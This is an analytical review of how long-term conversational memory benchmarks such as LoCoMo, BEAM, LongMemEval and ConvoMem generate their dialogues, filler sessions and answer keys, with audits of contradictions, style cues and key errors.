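| LoCoMo | Personas and dated events | A running summary, averaging 132 tokens, and retrieved notes on what each speaker said |
| BEAM, assistant's replies | Profile, relationships and plan | The recent turns and a compressed summary of older ones |
| EverMemBench | Teams, tasks and their timelines | Summaries of the last 7 and the last 30 days, and the leader's instructions from the day before |
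| Hu, Dai and colleagues' medical dialogues | Patient's profile and medical timeline | Nothing |

The process that generates these tests of long memory therefore works from only a short record of the conversation. In LoCoMo, the summary is less than 1% as long as the average finished conversation used to test other systems.

One reason for this is the amount of text the model would have to process. If the assistant model in a million-token BEAM conversation reread everything before each of its 1,067 replies, it would process about 530 million tokens to write one conversation. A ten-million-token history is too long for most models' input. Giving the model the full text would help but would not prevent every contradiction, because the models that Li and colleagues tested had everything they had written in their input and still contradicted it.

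When a summary drops a detail, the generator may reinvent it in a later session. Maharana and colleagues print an example of such a loss. On 25 May, Melanie says that she ran a charity race "last Saturday". The prompt for the summary asks for time references wherever possible, but the summary mentions the race without a date. If the date comes up in a later session and the model has not received it some other way, it has to guess. The event graph helps only at first, since the prompt for each session includes just the events that have happened since the previous one.

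LoCoMo's summaries can also lose information at each session, because the model writes each one from the previous summary and the latest session. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each rewriting, it has about a 6% chance of surviving 26 of them (0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.06), and the average conversation has 27 sessions. The pipeline also converts every turn into a short factual statement, which LoCoMo calls an observation, and retrieves the relevant ones when a speaker replies. These observations offset the loss if the search finds the right one and it kept the detail. In another printed example, Caroline says that she went to a support group "yesterday", but the observation about the visit has no date.

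Hu, Chen and colleagues write each weekly and monthly summary from the original messages and tasks, so that losses do not build up from one summary to the next. A remark from five weeks ago is still outside both windows, so in a simulated year of chat the task plan has to include anything that must be remembered for longer than a month. They argue that this plan fully determines the facts and leaves the generator only the wording. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because Uddin and colleagues, who also generate from detailed specifications, report that models add plausible details that nobody specified.

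BEAM allows such additions by design, because the simulated user may invent answers to the assistant's questions. The prompt for each answer includes the current and earlier stages of the plan but not the later ones. Suppose the assistant asks Mara in the third stage whether she has a pet, and the simulated user invents a cat in reply. If the seventh stage contains a bullet about her cat allergy, the program will still include it, because the bullet and the message based on it were written before that reply.

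The medical dialogues go furthest in separating the sessions. The generator writes each consultation from the patient's profile and the facts of that one medical event, and a program then puts the consultations in order. Details from one visit therefore cannot leak into another. But if the profile does not say how many children the patient has, the patient may mention two in a 1998 consultation and three in a 2005 one.

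Hu, Dai and colleagues report that writing the visits separately raised coherence from 0.87 to 0.92 out of 1. Their measure compares the similarity of neighbouring utterances and penalizes sudden changes, so an abrupt change of topic would lower the score but the extra child would not affect it.

With a plan, the main events and their order, the people in the user's life and any dates written into the plan stay consistent. Small details, such as which floor Mara's flat is on, can still change between sessions. Benchmarks of single-fact recall often ask about such details, and a question writer who reads only one session will not know that another contradicts it.

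### Checking the finished dialogue

LoCoMo relied on human annotators to fix inconsistencies that its event graph had not prevented. They edited nearly 15% of the turns, or about 88 in a conversation of average length, and removed or replaced about 19% of the images. Some edits added missing context about images or brought the dialogue into line with the event graph, so the 15% is not a contradiction rate. In one case, a speaker's postcard came from a grandmother in one message and from an antique shop in another. The annotator changed the second message to say that the grandmother had got it from the shop. In another case, the graph had Joseph attending a photography workshop but the dialogue had him doing a photoshoot, so the annotator changed the photoshoot to a workshop. Annotators could also delete events from the graph if they never came up in the conversation.

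Maharana and colleagues do not report how many contradictions their annotators missed, but evidence from stories suggests that people can miss many. Li and colleagues gave the 200 stories with planted errors to two professional web novelists, who found 17% of the errors, while the checker found 55%. Careful people could probably do better, since the novelists earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days. A model had also chosen and planted the errors, which may have made them easier for the checker, itself a model, to find. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a dialogue is consistent because somebody read it.

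Reading samples is even less likely to find contradictions, because the reader has to see both conflicting passages. BEAM's raters read 25 exchanges at the start of each conversation, 25 in the middle and 25 near the end, with several random ones in between. In the longest conversations, which average 7,757 exchanges, the three blocks cover about 1% of the text. If two conflicting passages are placed at random, the chance that both fall in those blocks is about one in ten thousand. The raters' high coherence scores are therefore evidence that the conversations flow well from one message to the next, but little evidence that distant parts agree.

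*M3Exam* uses models to audit its conversations in two ways. One audit looks for contradictions and persona changes within short stretches of a conversation, and the other looks for errors that span more than one stretch. Experts inspect the result.

Comparing each conversation with a record avoids the problem of distance. Uddin and colleagues built their benchmark, Memora, around a simulator that stores, before and after every session, everything the assistant should remember about the user. A session's specification might be "update: lease start, from 1 May to 15 May". A program turns this into yes-or-no questions about whether the user expressed an update, whether the item and value were right, and whether the conversation was free of extra or outdated information. Three models check each conversation against these questions. If any model answers no to any question, the conversation goes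 back to the generator, up to a fixed number of times. Most conversations pass after a few attempts.

Requiring all three to agree makes it harder for a flawed conversation to pass. If each model misses 45% of flaws, as the checker did with the planted story errors, and they miss them independently, only 9% of flaws get past all three (0.45³ ≈ 0.09). If all three miss the same flaws, 45% get past. The actual share is probably in between, since models trained on similar text tend to miss some of the same flaws. Requiring agreement also rejects more good conversations. If each model independently rejects 5% of them, the three together reject about 14%.

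People then read 5% of a persona's sessions, and a single inconsistency fails the whole batch. This check is less likely to catch errors when a persona has fewer sessions. For a simulated month, a persona has about 615 sessions, so the annotators read 31. If 2% of the sessions were flawed, a sample of that size would contain a flawed one only 47% of the time. The chance would be 15% for a simulated week, where annotators read eight of 155 sessions, and 87% for a quarter, which has almost 2,000. A small batch can therefore pass with several errors, even if the annotators are perfect.

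A generator's word probabilities offer an easier way to decide where to look for contradictions. Li and colleagues measured how uncertain two Qwen models were about each next word. In passages that contained contradictions, the uncertainty was 12% higher than in the text as a whole for the larger model and 19% higher for the smaller. A builder with access to these probabilities could check the most uncertain passages first, though the difference is too small to identify contradictions by itself.

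### Planned changes

Mara's lease makes checking harder because some inconsistencies are deliberate. A checker that sees only the transcript may flag turns 12 and 240, and an annotator told to edit anything inconsistent with an earlier turn could "correct" the second date and invalidate the question about it. An update differs from an accident in that the plan lists it and the dialogue presents the new date as a change.

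The record therefore has to store when each value holds, as well as the value:

| Fact | Value | Holds from | Holds until | Stated in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease start | 1 May | 3 March | 14 April | Turn 12 |
| Lease start | 15 May | 14 April | no end date | Turn 240 |

A checker can now treat "my lease starts on 1 May" as correct in a March session and as an error in a May session. Mara can still say in May that the lease was originally due to start on the 1st, so the checker also has to recognize statements about the past. Memora's simulator keeps a record of this kind and enforces rules such as not updating an item that does not exist yet. In the month-long version, a persona's history averages 374 changes to the record, of which 63% are additions, 16% updates and 21% deletions.

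In BEAM, a model first writes the plan, and GPT-4.1 then adds three bullet points to every stage to support questions about contradictions, updated facts and standing instructions. Tavakoli and colleagues found that asking for these points in the first pass gave worse plans and less reliable coverage. The generator in *Compare Before You Pack* (2026) writes each history in four chapters of eight sessions, and its prompt requires the third chapter to introduce an explicit change. This guarantees that every history has an update, but if the changes always come in the third chapter, their position could become an artefact.

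Rules can also separate changes from contradictions without a full record, though less accurately. *BeliefShift* (2026), which tests how assistants handle users whose opinions change, schedules the changes and then filters out logically impossible sequences, such as a user holding two opposing positions in the same session. The filter treats opposing positions in different sessions as a change of mind, so if the generator mistakenly reverses a user's opinion between sessions, the error goes undetected unless a separate check compares the dialogue with the schedule.

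BEAM includes deliberate contradictions, and its results suggest that models would miss accidental ones too. None of the four models that Tavakoli and colleagues tested scored above 0.053 out of 1 on questions that require pointing out a contradiction, at any conversation length and with any of three ways of using the history. These were small or older models, and a model told to look for contradictions would do better. But if the model writing the assistant's replies is no better at noticing them, it will not comment when Mara's floor changes from the second to the fourth, and no reply in the transcript will point a human checker to the mistake.

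## Reaching great length with filler conversations

Continuing a story turn by turn gets harder as the history grows, because a model has to write every turn and each new turn can contradict more earlier ones. But most of a long history is irrelevant to any one question, and benchmark builders have found easier ways to get this filler.

### Three ways to add length

BEAM (Tavakoli and colleagues) reaches ten million tokens within a single story by linking ten plans for the same user. The filler for a question about Mara's lease would therefore be conversations about the rest of her life, including others about her landlord and her move. Filler this similar to the evidence can mislead a search. It is also expensive to generate and, like any long generated story, contains contradictions.

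A builder can instead join unrelated sessions. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Memory Construction and Retrieval for Personalized Conversational Agents*, made Long-MT-Bench+ this way from MT-Bench+, an older set of chats with an AI assistant. Those chats average 13.3 exchanges (a user's message and the reply to it), so the team merged five consecutive chats into each conversation. The benchmark has only 11 conversations, each with about 65 exchanges and 19,000 tokens. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, point out that it has no session dates and no labels showing where the answers are. Without dates, it cannot test whether a system knows how long ago the user said something.

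One of these conversations moves from the base rate fallacy to an inequality, the Alps and the Rhine, a probability problem and a puzzle about a running race. The question asks how many positive integers solve the second inequality "in the inequality question". Only one of the five chats mentions inequalities, so finding the right part of the history takes little memory. Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer such questions and GPT-4 rate the answers out of 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 63.9 with the whole conversation, and 82.9 or 84.9, depending on the search method, with only the three exchanges that best matched the question. Search helped less on LoCoMo, whose sessions follow one friendship. There the model scored 54.2 with the whole conversation and 65.6 or 58.0 with about 50 retrieved exchanges. GPT-3.5 Turbo reads long text badly and the two tests used different amounts of retrieved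 text, so the unrelated topics probably explain only part of the difference.

Still, the result fits the objection by Tavakoli and colleagues that abrupt changes of topic make sessions joined from different users easy to separate, which reduces the need to reason over the whole history. Real users also change topic abruptly, and Mara might ask about her lease on Monday and about soup on Tuesday. But no real history switches from one person to another, with a lawyer in one session and a schoolchild in the next presented as the same user.

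The remaining method is to write a few sessions that contain the evidence and hide them among many that don't. LongMemEval does this, following the "needle in a haystack" test, which hides a short fact in a long document. Adding more of the other sessions can make a history ten times longer without any new evidence.

### How LongMemEval builds a history

Wu and colleagues started with a hand-written list of 164 topics a user might discuss, such as commuting, pets, graduations and kitchen furniture. For each one, Llama 3 70B wrote a long paragraph of invented personal facts. In one, the user is a marketing specialist who works 40 hours in an average week and up to 50 during busy campaigns.

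Llama 3 70B then proposed questions and answers from these paragraphs, and GPT-4o proposed some for three of the question types. The models produced about 1,000 questions per type. Most were unsatisfactory, and about 5% ended up in the benchmark, many of them rewritten by people. People also turned 30 of the finished questions into questions with a false premise, which a system should decline to answer.

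Next, people split each answer into evidence statements. For example, the answer to "How many hours do I work in a typical week during peak campaign seasons?" is 50, which they split into two facts that are both needed to answer the question: the user averages 40 hours a week, and busy campaigns add 10.

Each statement gets its own session, in which one copy of Llama 3 70B plays the user and another plays the assistant for at most ten exchanges. The user's prompt contains the background paragraph and the statement, with instructions to reveal the fact indirectly, in a message of one or two simple sentences, and to leave out the other statements that belong to the same question. In the marketing example, the user asks for help with a résumé and mentions the extra hours along the way.

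Three researchers on the team then read every evidence session. They made sure the fact was there, the other facts had not leaked in, and dates and times sounded like something a person would type. They edited roughly 70% of the sessions and marked the turns that hold evidence. In a few sessions, the model playing the user had started acting as the assistant, and the researchers discarded those they could not repair. Building and filtering the dataset took about 400 hours of human work.

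The filler comes last, and it has a fixed recipe:

- 25% comes from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share.
- 25% comes from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by language models.
- 50% comes from LongMemEval's own pipeline, from simulated sessions about other items on the list of 164.

A program shuffles the filler and evidence sessions together, then restores the order of the evidence if the question depends on it. If the evidence has fixed dates, the program then assigns the filler dates that fit around them. Otherwise, it picks random dates in May 2023.

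According to Wu and colleagues' published instructions, the program that builds the short version, LongMemEval-S, aims for 80 filler sessions but has a length limit of 115,000 tokens, so a typical history ends at about 48. The long version takes 500 sessions and has no such limit. The 115,000 figure is approximate. Wu, Chen and colleagues counted an average of 104,000 tokens, and *HeadMem* (2026), which tests a way of compressing conversation histories, reports 99,000 to 107,000. *UTILMEM* (2026), a newer benchmark that matches its own length to LongMemEval-S, gives a mean of 122,000. Different token counters and formatting probably account for much of this variation.

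The filler makes the questions much harder. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of them correctly when given only the evidence sessions and 60.6% when given the full history.

### Filler that changes the answer

One LongMemEval question is "How many musical instruments do I currently own?" The evidence sessions mention a piano, two guitars and a drum set, so the answer is four. If the user in a filler session asks how to restring a cello, the correct answer becomes five and the answer key is wrong. Such errors are easy to introduce because the ShareGPT conversations came from many different people, and the history presents them all as one user.

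The risk of a conflict grows with the length of the history. If one filler session in a thousand conflicts with a given question, a history with 46 filler sessions has a 4.5% chance of containing a conflict, and one with 498 has a 39% chance. Checking by hand is also a lot of work, because even the short version has 500 questions with 46 filler sessions each, or 23,000 pairs.

In September 2025, almost a year after the first release, Wu and colleagues published a cleaned version without the filler sessions they had found to interfere with correct answers. Scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable, and developers do not always report which one they used. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) tested a memory system on the cleaned version, and it answered 479 and 475 of the 500 questions correctly in two runs. Chronos, a rival system, scored 478, but its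 developers do not say which version they tested. When leading systems are this close, a few faulty histories could change their order.

The cleaned version still has problems with dates. Wu and colleagues specify that the question comes after every session in the history. But in a ten-question preview of a copy of the cleaned version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, six questions have at least one evidence session with a later timestamp than the question. A system that took the timestamps literally would have to ignore those sessions because they would not have happened yet.

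Builders can reduce conflicts by screening filler by topic. *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark that mixes text with other media, rejects any filler that mentions the people or things in the evidence. This protects the answer key but makes the test easier. If no filler session mentions a lease, a search for the word "lease" finds turns 12 and 240 and little else. *UTILMEM* instead generates distractors from the same domain as the evidence, and these outnumber the unrelated sessions. This makes the test harder, but each distractor needs a careful check because a session about a similar lease can easily contain a second answer.

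### Style as a cue

Pakhomov and colleagues object that LongMemEval takes its filler from different sources than its evidence, so a system could identify the evidence sessions by their style. This cue would be especially useful to a memory system that has to decide what to store before it knows the question, because it can recognize a style without knowing the question.

Suppose a detector uses such a cue to flag 90% of evidence sessions and wrongly flags 10% of filler sessions. In a history of 48 sessions, 2 of which hold evidence, it would flag an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 evidence sessions and 0.1 × 46 = 4.6 filler sessions. The system would then read about 6 sessions, or some 14,000 tokens instead of 105,000. If the two detections are independent, the detector would flag both evidence sessions 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

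| Detector | Sessions left, of 48 | Chance that both evidence sessions are among them |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of evidence and 10% of filler | 6.4 | 81% |
| Flags 70% of evidence and 30% of filler | 15.2 | 49% |
| Flags 60% of evidence and 40% of filler | 19.6 | 36% |
| Recognizes ShareGPT and UltraChat sessions, and discards only those | 25 | 100% |

The last row is the closest to LongMemEval, and it shows that the objection is only half right. Half of the filler comes from the same pipeline as the evidence, though Pakhomov and colleagues write as if all of it came from elsewhere. A detector that identified every ShareGPT and UltraChat session would still leave 23 simulated filler sessions. To get down to 6 sessions, it would also have to discard about 80% of those, and the main difference it could use is that people edited most of the evidence sessions.

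The cue also becomes less useful as the history gets longer. In a history of 500 sessions, the 90% detector would leave about 52 sessions, more than an entire LongMemEval-S history.

The style difference is easy to see. In the Hugging Face preview, three of the first five questions have an evidence session in which the user asks for advice and then introduces the fact with "By the way". One user wants a good car detailer and adds that the car has just had its first service. The prompt's instruction to disclose facts indirectly probably causes this. The simulated filler likely follows the same pattern, but few people who paste an essay into ChatGPT for correction would write this way.

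Other cues in LongMemEval have nothing to do with style:

- **Session identifiers.** Those of the evidence sessions begin with "answer", while those in the borrowed filler begin with "sharegpt" or "ultrachat". A tester who passes the identifiers to the system gives the answer's location away. *HeadMem* gives each session only a number and a date.
- **Question identifiers.** Those of questions to decline end in "abs". Chanhnourack checked that renaming the questions did not change what the system retrieved.
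- **Dates.** In all ten previewed questions, which are all about time, the evidence sessions have the same date as the question. If the filler covers other days, the date alone singles out the evidence.
- **Position within a session.** The editors tried to spread the evidence across different positions, but most of it is still near the start. A system that stored only the opening of every session would lose less than it should.

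Pakhomov and colleagues did not measure how much the difference in style helps a system, and nobody seems to have measured it for LongMemEval since. GPT-4o's drop from 87.0% to 60.6% suggests that, in 2024, a strong model with the full history in its prompt could not use this difference to keep the filler from lowering its score. The drop is weak evidence about memory systems, because they could learn to use the difference when deciding what to store.

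The closest measurement comes from *VoiceLongMemEval* (2026), which tests whether assistants remember how a user sounded. Its long histories contain 40 of LongMemEval's filler sessions, labelled as neutral in tone, and at least six emotional sessions as distractors. Ranking the sessions by the density of their emotional labels, without using the question, put an evidence session first in 13.1% of cases, compared with 3.3% for a random ranking. The paper accepts this result because it is below its limit of 15%.

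But 13.1% is close to one in seven, which is about what a system would score by ignoring all 40 neutral sessions and guessing among the one evidence session and six distractors. For a system that can see the labels, nearly all the difficulty therefore comes from the distractors, and the borrowed filler mostly adds length. The builders also ranked sessions by length, and an evidence session never came first. Chance would have put one first in a few percent of cases, so the evidence sessions may well tend toward the lengths that the ranking placed lower.

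The objection applies more strongly to *MOSAIC* than to LongMemEval, because *MOSAIC* takes all its filler dialogue from the 29,149 ShareGPT and UltraChat sessions that Wu and colleagues released and generates none itself.

### One pipeline for evidence and filler

Pakhomov and colleagues address this by generating the filler in the same way as the evidence conversations. In ConvoMem, a model invents office workers and situations for them, and writes the question, the answer and the messages that contain the evidence. A model then writes full conversations of 80 to 120 messages. The filler therefore has the same kinds of users, subjects and lengths as the evidence conversations. A history can contain up to 300 conversations. A model has to write all of the filler, whereas LongMemEval reuses existing conversations for half of its filler.

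This removes the difference between sources, but ConvoMem's construction rules could leave other cues. The model that writes a conversation has to include the evidence message word for word, so that a program can confirm by text matching that the message is there. The pipeline produces the message before the conversation around it and picks a model at random for each step, so the two may come from different models. Pakhomov and colleagues' examples of evidence are compact and complete, such as "I bought 50 shares of NVDA at $420 each". A message like that could stand out among a hundred looser ones, and a detector that compares each message with its neighbours might find it even if the conversations as a whole are indistinguishable.

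Under the placement rule, the first evidence message must appear in the first conversation, the second in the second, and so on. This order probably applies only to the evidence conversations, before the program mixes in the filler. If it applied to the finished history, a system could find all the evidence by reading the first few conversations. Under either reading, no conversation contains more than one piece of evidence for a question, so a system that has found one can skip the rest of that conversation. Pakhomov and colleagues did not test whether a system can use any of these cues to find evidence, and they did not test LongMemEval for differences in style.

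*VoxMem* (2026), a benchmark of spoken conversations, reuses the evidence sessions for one question as distractors for other questions, so these distractors do not need to be matched in style. A detector that does not know the question cannot tell whether such a session is evidence or a distractor. The builders have to make sure that a reused session does not contain an answer to the new question. *VoxMem* also borrows ordinary filler from an existing collection of spoken dialogues and trims it to the length of its own sessions, so that length does not reveal which sessions are filler.

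### A test for builders

A builder can test for cues by training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell evidence sessions from filler. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, tested two classifiers on 698 evidence sessions and 698 filler sessions. Each was trained on four fifths of the sessions and tested on the remaining fifth, and this was repeated until every session had been tested. All sessions belonging to one question stayed on the same side of the split, so that a classifier could not score well by recognizing the question's subject. The classifiers found only a weak signal, with no particular feature of style behind it. Since a single pipeline had generated both kinds of session, this is some evidence that ConvoMem's remedy can work.

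To run the test on a benchmark like LongMemEval, a builder would take these steps:

1. Collect the evidence sessions, about 950 in LongMemEval, and draw the same number of filler sessions from the same histories.
2. Remove identifiers and dates, and keep only one copy of any filler session that appears in several histories. Otherwise the classifier can memorize it.
3. Train a simple classifier on word counts and a stronger one based on a language model, with the sessions split by question.
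4. Compare the accuracy with 50%. With about 1,900 sessions, a classifier that has learned nothing will usually score within about 2.3 percentage points of that.
5. Repeat the test using only length, date or position in the history, and then on single messages, which would reveal a pasted sentence.

The same calculation applies to the classifier's two error rates. A classifier that flags 60% of evidence and 40% of filler is clearly better than chance, but it leaves about 20 of 48 sessions and keeps both evidence sessions only 36% of the time, so few systems would gain much from it. If a classifier fails, a stronger one might still find a cue.

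A classifier may also succeed because the sessions differ in content rather than style. Evidence sessions contain personal facts, and many ShareGPT sessions contain none. A memory system that stores personal facts and ignores a request to debug some code is working as intended, even though a classifier could use the same difference. To separate content from style, the builder can rerun the test with only the simulated half of the filler, which also contains personal facts.

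Finding out whether real systems exploit a cue takes another experiment. The builder has one model rewrite every session, both evidence and filler, in the same style, and then tests the same systems on the original and rewritten versions. If the scores drop, the systems may have been relying on style, or the rewriting may have damaged the evidence. Giving the systems only the rewritten evidence sessions would show which, because damaged evidence would lower their scores there too.

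## Writing the questions and the answer key

A benchmark about Mara's move needs the question "When does my lease start?", the answer "15 May" and a pointer to turn 240. Builders can produce these in three orders.

- Conversation first: the transcript already exists. A person or a model reads it, thinks of a question, and writes down the answer and the turns that contain it.
- Evidence first: a model writes the question, the answer and the one or two messages in which Mara gives her dates. It then writes conversations around those messages.
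- Script first: a program draws up a list of dated facts, including the change to the lease on 14 April. A language model turns the list into chat, and the program fills in the question and the answer from the list.

When a language model writes the answer key, the risk of errors grows with the amount of text it has to read. A model that has just written two messages about a lease will rarely get the date wrong, but one that has to find the date in 240 turns, and notice that it changed, is doing the same task as the systems being tested. If it could do that reliably, systems built on similar models would score well on the benchmark.

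### Questions from a finished conversation

Pan and colleagues started with the conversations and had GPT-4 write questions about them. LoCoMo's official questions had not been released when they ran their experiments, so they had GPT-4 write question-and-answer pairs for each session. For Long-MT-Bench+, they took a dataset with only 54 long-range questions, all written by people. They gave GPT-4 these questions as examples and had it write one question for each dialogue topic.

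Reading one session at a time makes GPT-4's job easier, but the resulting answer key can be right for the session and wrong for the whole history. Given only Mara's session of 3 March, a model could reasonably write "When does my lease start?" and answer "1 May". It also can't write a question that needs two sessions. Long-MT-Bench+ mostly avoids these problems because each topic comes up in only one chat. They are more likely in LoCoMo, where the speakers discuss the same lives for months. Pan and colleagues later added results on the official questions, but their main LoCoMo results use the questions GPT-4 wrote.

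*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026) reproduces several of the official entries. Each has a question, an answer, a category number and a pointer such as D6:9, for the ninth turn of the sixth session. The pointer lets anyone check in seconds that the answer is in the conversation, but it doesn't help them check whether something later changes the answer or whether another answer is equally good.

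The question in one LoCoMo entry is what Jon and Gina have in common, and the answer is that both lost their jobs and decided to start businesses. Two other entries from the same conversation give "Contemporary" as Jon's favorite style of dance and as Gina's. A system that replied "they both love contemporary dance" would be right according to these two entries but wrong according to the first. Petrov and colleagues use the three entries to argue that LoCoMo's question categories overlap. The entries also show how easily someone who has found one good answer stops looking for others.

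Some answers in the key are inferences. The question "What might John's financial status be?" has the answer "Middle-class or wealthy", and its evidence is a remark by John that his kids have so much and others don't. Petrov and colleagues, who work for a company with its own memory system, object that this tests reasoning and not memory. LoCoMo includes such questions on purpose, though, and Tanguturi (2026), in *ATANT v1.1*, counts only 96 in that category, about 6% of the 1,540 questions that most testers use. Marking them is a bigger difficulty, because the pointer to the evidence doesn't show whether "comfortable" should count as correct.

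### Errors in LoCoMo's key

The audit by penfieldlabs checked the 1,540 answerable questions and found 99 (6.4%) whose answer or wording was wrong in a way that would affect scores. A system that answered every question correctly would therefore match the key on only 1,441, which gives a ceiling of about 93.6%. A system can exceed this ceiling if it makes the same mistakes as the key or if a lenient judge accepts its wrong answers.

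Three kinds of error show how a key can go wrong.

In one entry, the answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB". The speaker says only "this beauty" and shares a picture with the caption "a red sports car". The car's model appears in a separate field for the search terms used to find the picture, which memory systems never receive. The answer may well describe the car in the picture, but no system could get it from the history.

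Another entry depends on "last Saturday", said on a Thursday. The preceding Saturday is five days earlier, but the key gives Sunday, so a system that calculates the date correctly is marked wrong. The entry is probably about Melanie's charity race, whose date was also left out of LoCoMo's running summary.

The largest group that penfieldlabs counts separately is 24 questions that attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. In a chat between Mara and her flatmate, such a question might ask when Mara starts her new job, although only the flatmate has one. The correct answer is that Mara never mentioned a new job, so the question belongs with the unanswerable ones. But the answer key gives a date, so the benchmark penalizes systems that keep track of who said what.

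A university team made a second check while testing its own memory system. In *LazyMem*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran twelve methods on the 314 answerable questions from LoCoMo's last two conversations. Three expert annotators then reviewed every mark the judge had given, consulting the conversation where an answer key looked suspicious. They found 19 faulty keys, which had the wrong subject, a wrong date or a claim about time that the conversation did not support.

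The 19 errors are 6.1% of the 314 questions, and at penfieldlabs' rate one would expect 20. The agreement is reassuring, but the 314 questions are a subset of the 1,540, so many of the 19 errors may be among the 99. Yu and colleagues may also have missed some, because their annotators started from the systems' answers, and an error in the key is harder to notice if most systems agree with it. Yu and colleagues kept the 19 questions in their published scores and dropped them only when working out why their own system failed.

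Petrov and colleagues say they found many of the errors before reading about the 6.4% figure, which they cite from a discussion on LoCoMo's GitHub page. The percentage is identical, so they are probably citing the same count and not a third one.

Tanguturi found that, of the 446 questions a system should decline to answer, 444 have an empty answer and the other two have a yes or a no. He has a reason to find fault, because his company, Kenotic Labs, promotes a rival benchmark and the company's system scored 8.8% on part of LoCoMo, but anyone can check the count in the file.

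An empty answer in the key is correct when the conversation contains nothing to record, but it causes scoring errors if the marking program is not written to handle it. Tanguturi found that the LoCoMo test program released by Mem0, a company that makes memory software, marks every reply wrong when the key is empty, so a system that correctly declines to answer gets the same zero as one that invents an answer. He concludes that about 23% of the benchmark cannot be scored. That is true of Mem0's program but not of LoCoMo itself, since Maharana and colleagues scored these questions in their own tests and some models did well on them.

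*Mem0* (2025), the paper that introduced the Mem0 software, avoids the bug by leaving the category out. It explains that the reference answers were unavailable and that the expected behavior is to recognize the questions as unanswerable. But a marker who knows the expected behavior can mark the responses without reference answers.

| Who checked | What they sell or propose | Entries checked | Found |
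|---|---|---|---|
| penfieldlabs | A list of requirements for better benchmarks | 1,540 | 99 errors |
| Yu and colleagues | A memory system tested on LoCoMo | 314 of the same 1,540 | 19 faulty keys |
| Tanguturi | A rival benchmark | 446 unanswerable questions | 444 empty answers |

These audits do not show that language models write bad answer keys 6.4% of the time, because none of them establishes who wrote the faulty entries. penfieldlabs lists "hallucinated facts" among the errors, a term usually applied to models, while Yu and colleagues call theirs annotation errors, which suggests people. A person or a model could mix up two speakers or miscount the days back to Saturday. Keys made without language models have errors too. penfieldlabs cites an average of 3.3% across ten well-known machine-learning test sets, which Northcutt and colleagues measured in 2021. LoCoMo's rate is nearly twice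 that, but its entries require more reading than a label on a photograph does.

According to penfieldlabs, a newer benchmark called LoCoMo-Plus adds a category of its own and reuses all 1,540 questions unchanged, including the 99 faulty ones.

### Writing the evidence before the conversation

The builder can avoid searching a long transcript by deciding on the answer before the transcript exists. Pakhomov and colleagues do this for ConvoMem in three steps.

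First, a model invents situations for an office worker, usually 50 to 100 in a single call to avoid repetition. For each situation, it also writes a question the worker might naturally ask. Next, the model turns each situation, one at a time, into what Pakhomov and colleagues call an evidence core, which consists of a question, an answer and the messages that support the answer. Finally, a model writes a conversation around each evidence message.

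For Mara, the core might be:

```
question: When does my lease start?
answer:   15 May
evidence: 1. "I've signed for the flat, and the lease starts on 1 May."
          2. "My landlord says the lease now starts on 15 May."
```

Before generating any conversation, the pipeline checks that the core has the right number of messages and that the same speaker says all of them. If the question can still be answered with one message missing, the pipeline rejects the core and starts again. The cores are short enough that a person could read a few hundred in an afternoon, but Pakhomov and colleagues describe only checks by models and programs. ConvoMem's key is therefore self-generated ground truth, though the model had to get only a few sentences right when writing it.

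Some answers have to be calculated. In one published example, the user buys 50 shares, buys another 30, sells 20, and then asks how many they own. The answer, 60, relies on the unstated assumption that the user owned no shares to begin with. For questions about preferences, the answer is a rubric. For example, when a user who has praised one programming framework asks what to use for a new project, the rubric lists what a good recommendation should and should not include.

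The finished conversation must then contain the evidence. If the program that checks for this finds no exact match, it accepts a near match, measured by edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn one text into the other. This is a sensible way to allow for a lost comma, but it can also let through a wrong date. "My landlord says the lease now starts on 15 May." has 48 characters, and removing one of them changes the date to 5 May. A threshold loose enough to allow a missing comma would allow that change too. ConvoMem's later checks, in which small models answer each question from the finished conversations, should catch most such errors. Requiring exact matches for numbers and names would be a simpler protection.

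LongMemEval is also evidence first, with much more human work. Its key is machine-drafted, but people had the last word.

Writing the evidence first guarantees that the answer is somewhere in the history, but other messages may contradict it. The model has to fill around 100 messages with plausible talk about Mara's move, and it might have her mention in passing that she collects the keys on the 20th. The program that looks for the evidence message would still find it and accept the history.

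### BEAM's questions, from plan and chat together

Tavakoli and colleagues have a written plan before the conversation, so they could have taken BEAM's answers from the plan alone. They chose to use the plan to find good questions and the chat to write them:

1. GPT-4.1-mini reads the plan and picks bullet points that suit one ability. For updated facts it needs a pair, one with the original fact and one with the revision. For summaries and for questions about the order of events, it picks several.
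2. A program follows the index numbers from those bullets to the turns written from them.
3. GPT-4.1-mini reads the bullets and the turns, and writes a question, a candidate answer and a list of the messages that contain the answer.
4. A person reviews the candidates, discards invalid or unsupported ones and corrects small inconsistencies. Two questions per ability survive for each conversation, which makes 20 per conversation and 2,000 in all.

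In Mara's case, the model would receive the bullets about the lease and its change along with turns 12 and 240, so it would not have to search the other turns. A human reviewer could check the same two turns to see whether they support "15 May". This should prevent errors like the one about the Ferrari, where the answer key contains a detail that never appeared in the conversation.

However, a reviewer who reads only the cited turns cannot see whether a third turn changes the date again. The problem is worse for questions that the system should decline to answer, because GPT-4.1-mini writes these from the plan alone, and BEAM's simulated users can invent details that are not in the plan. If the assistant asked Mara whether she had paid a deposit, she might have replied that she put down £900. The plan would still not mention a deposit, so "How much is my deposit?" would look unanswerable.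 A reviewer who searched the conversation for "deposit" would miss "I put down £900" if the word appeared only in the assistant's question and the reviewer did not read on. BEAM has 200 of these questions, 20 of them on conversations of ten million tokens.

For the longest conversations, GPT-4.1-mini picks evidence by looking at only a few neighboring plans out of the ten at a time. A question can combine the first plan with the ninth only if that group is large enough to include both. Some questions about a ten-million-token history may therefore need evidence from only a small part of it.

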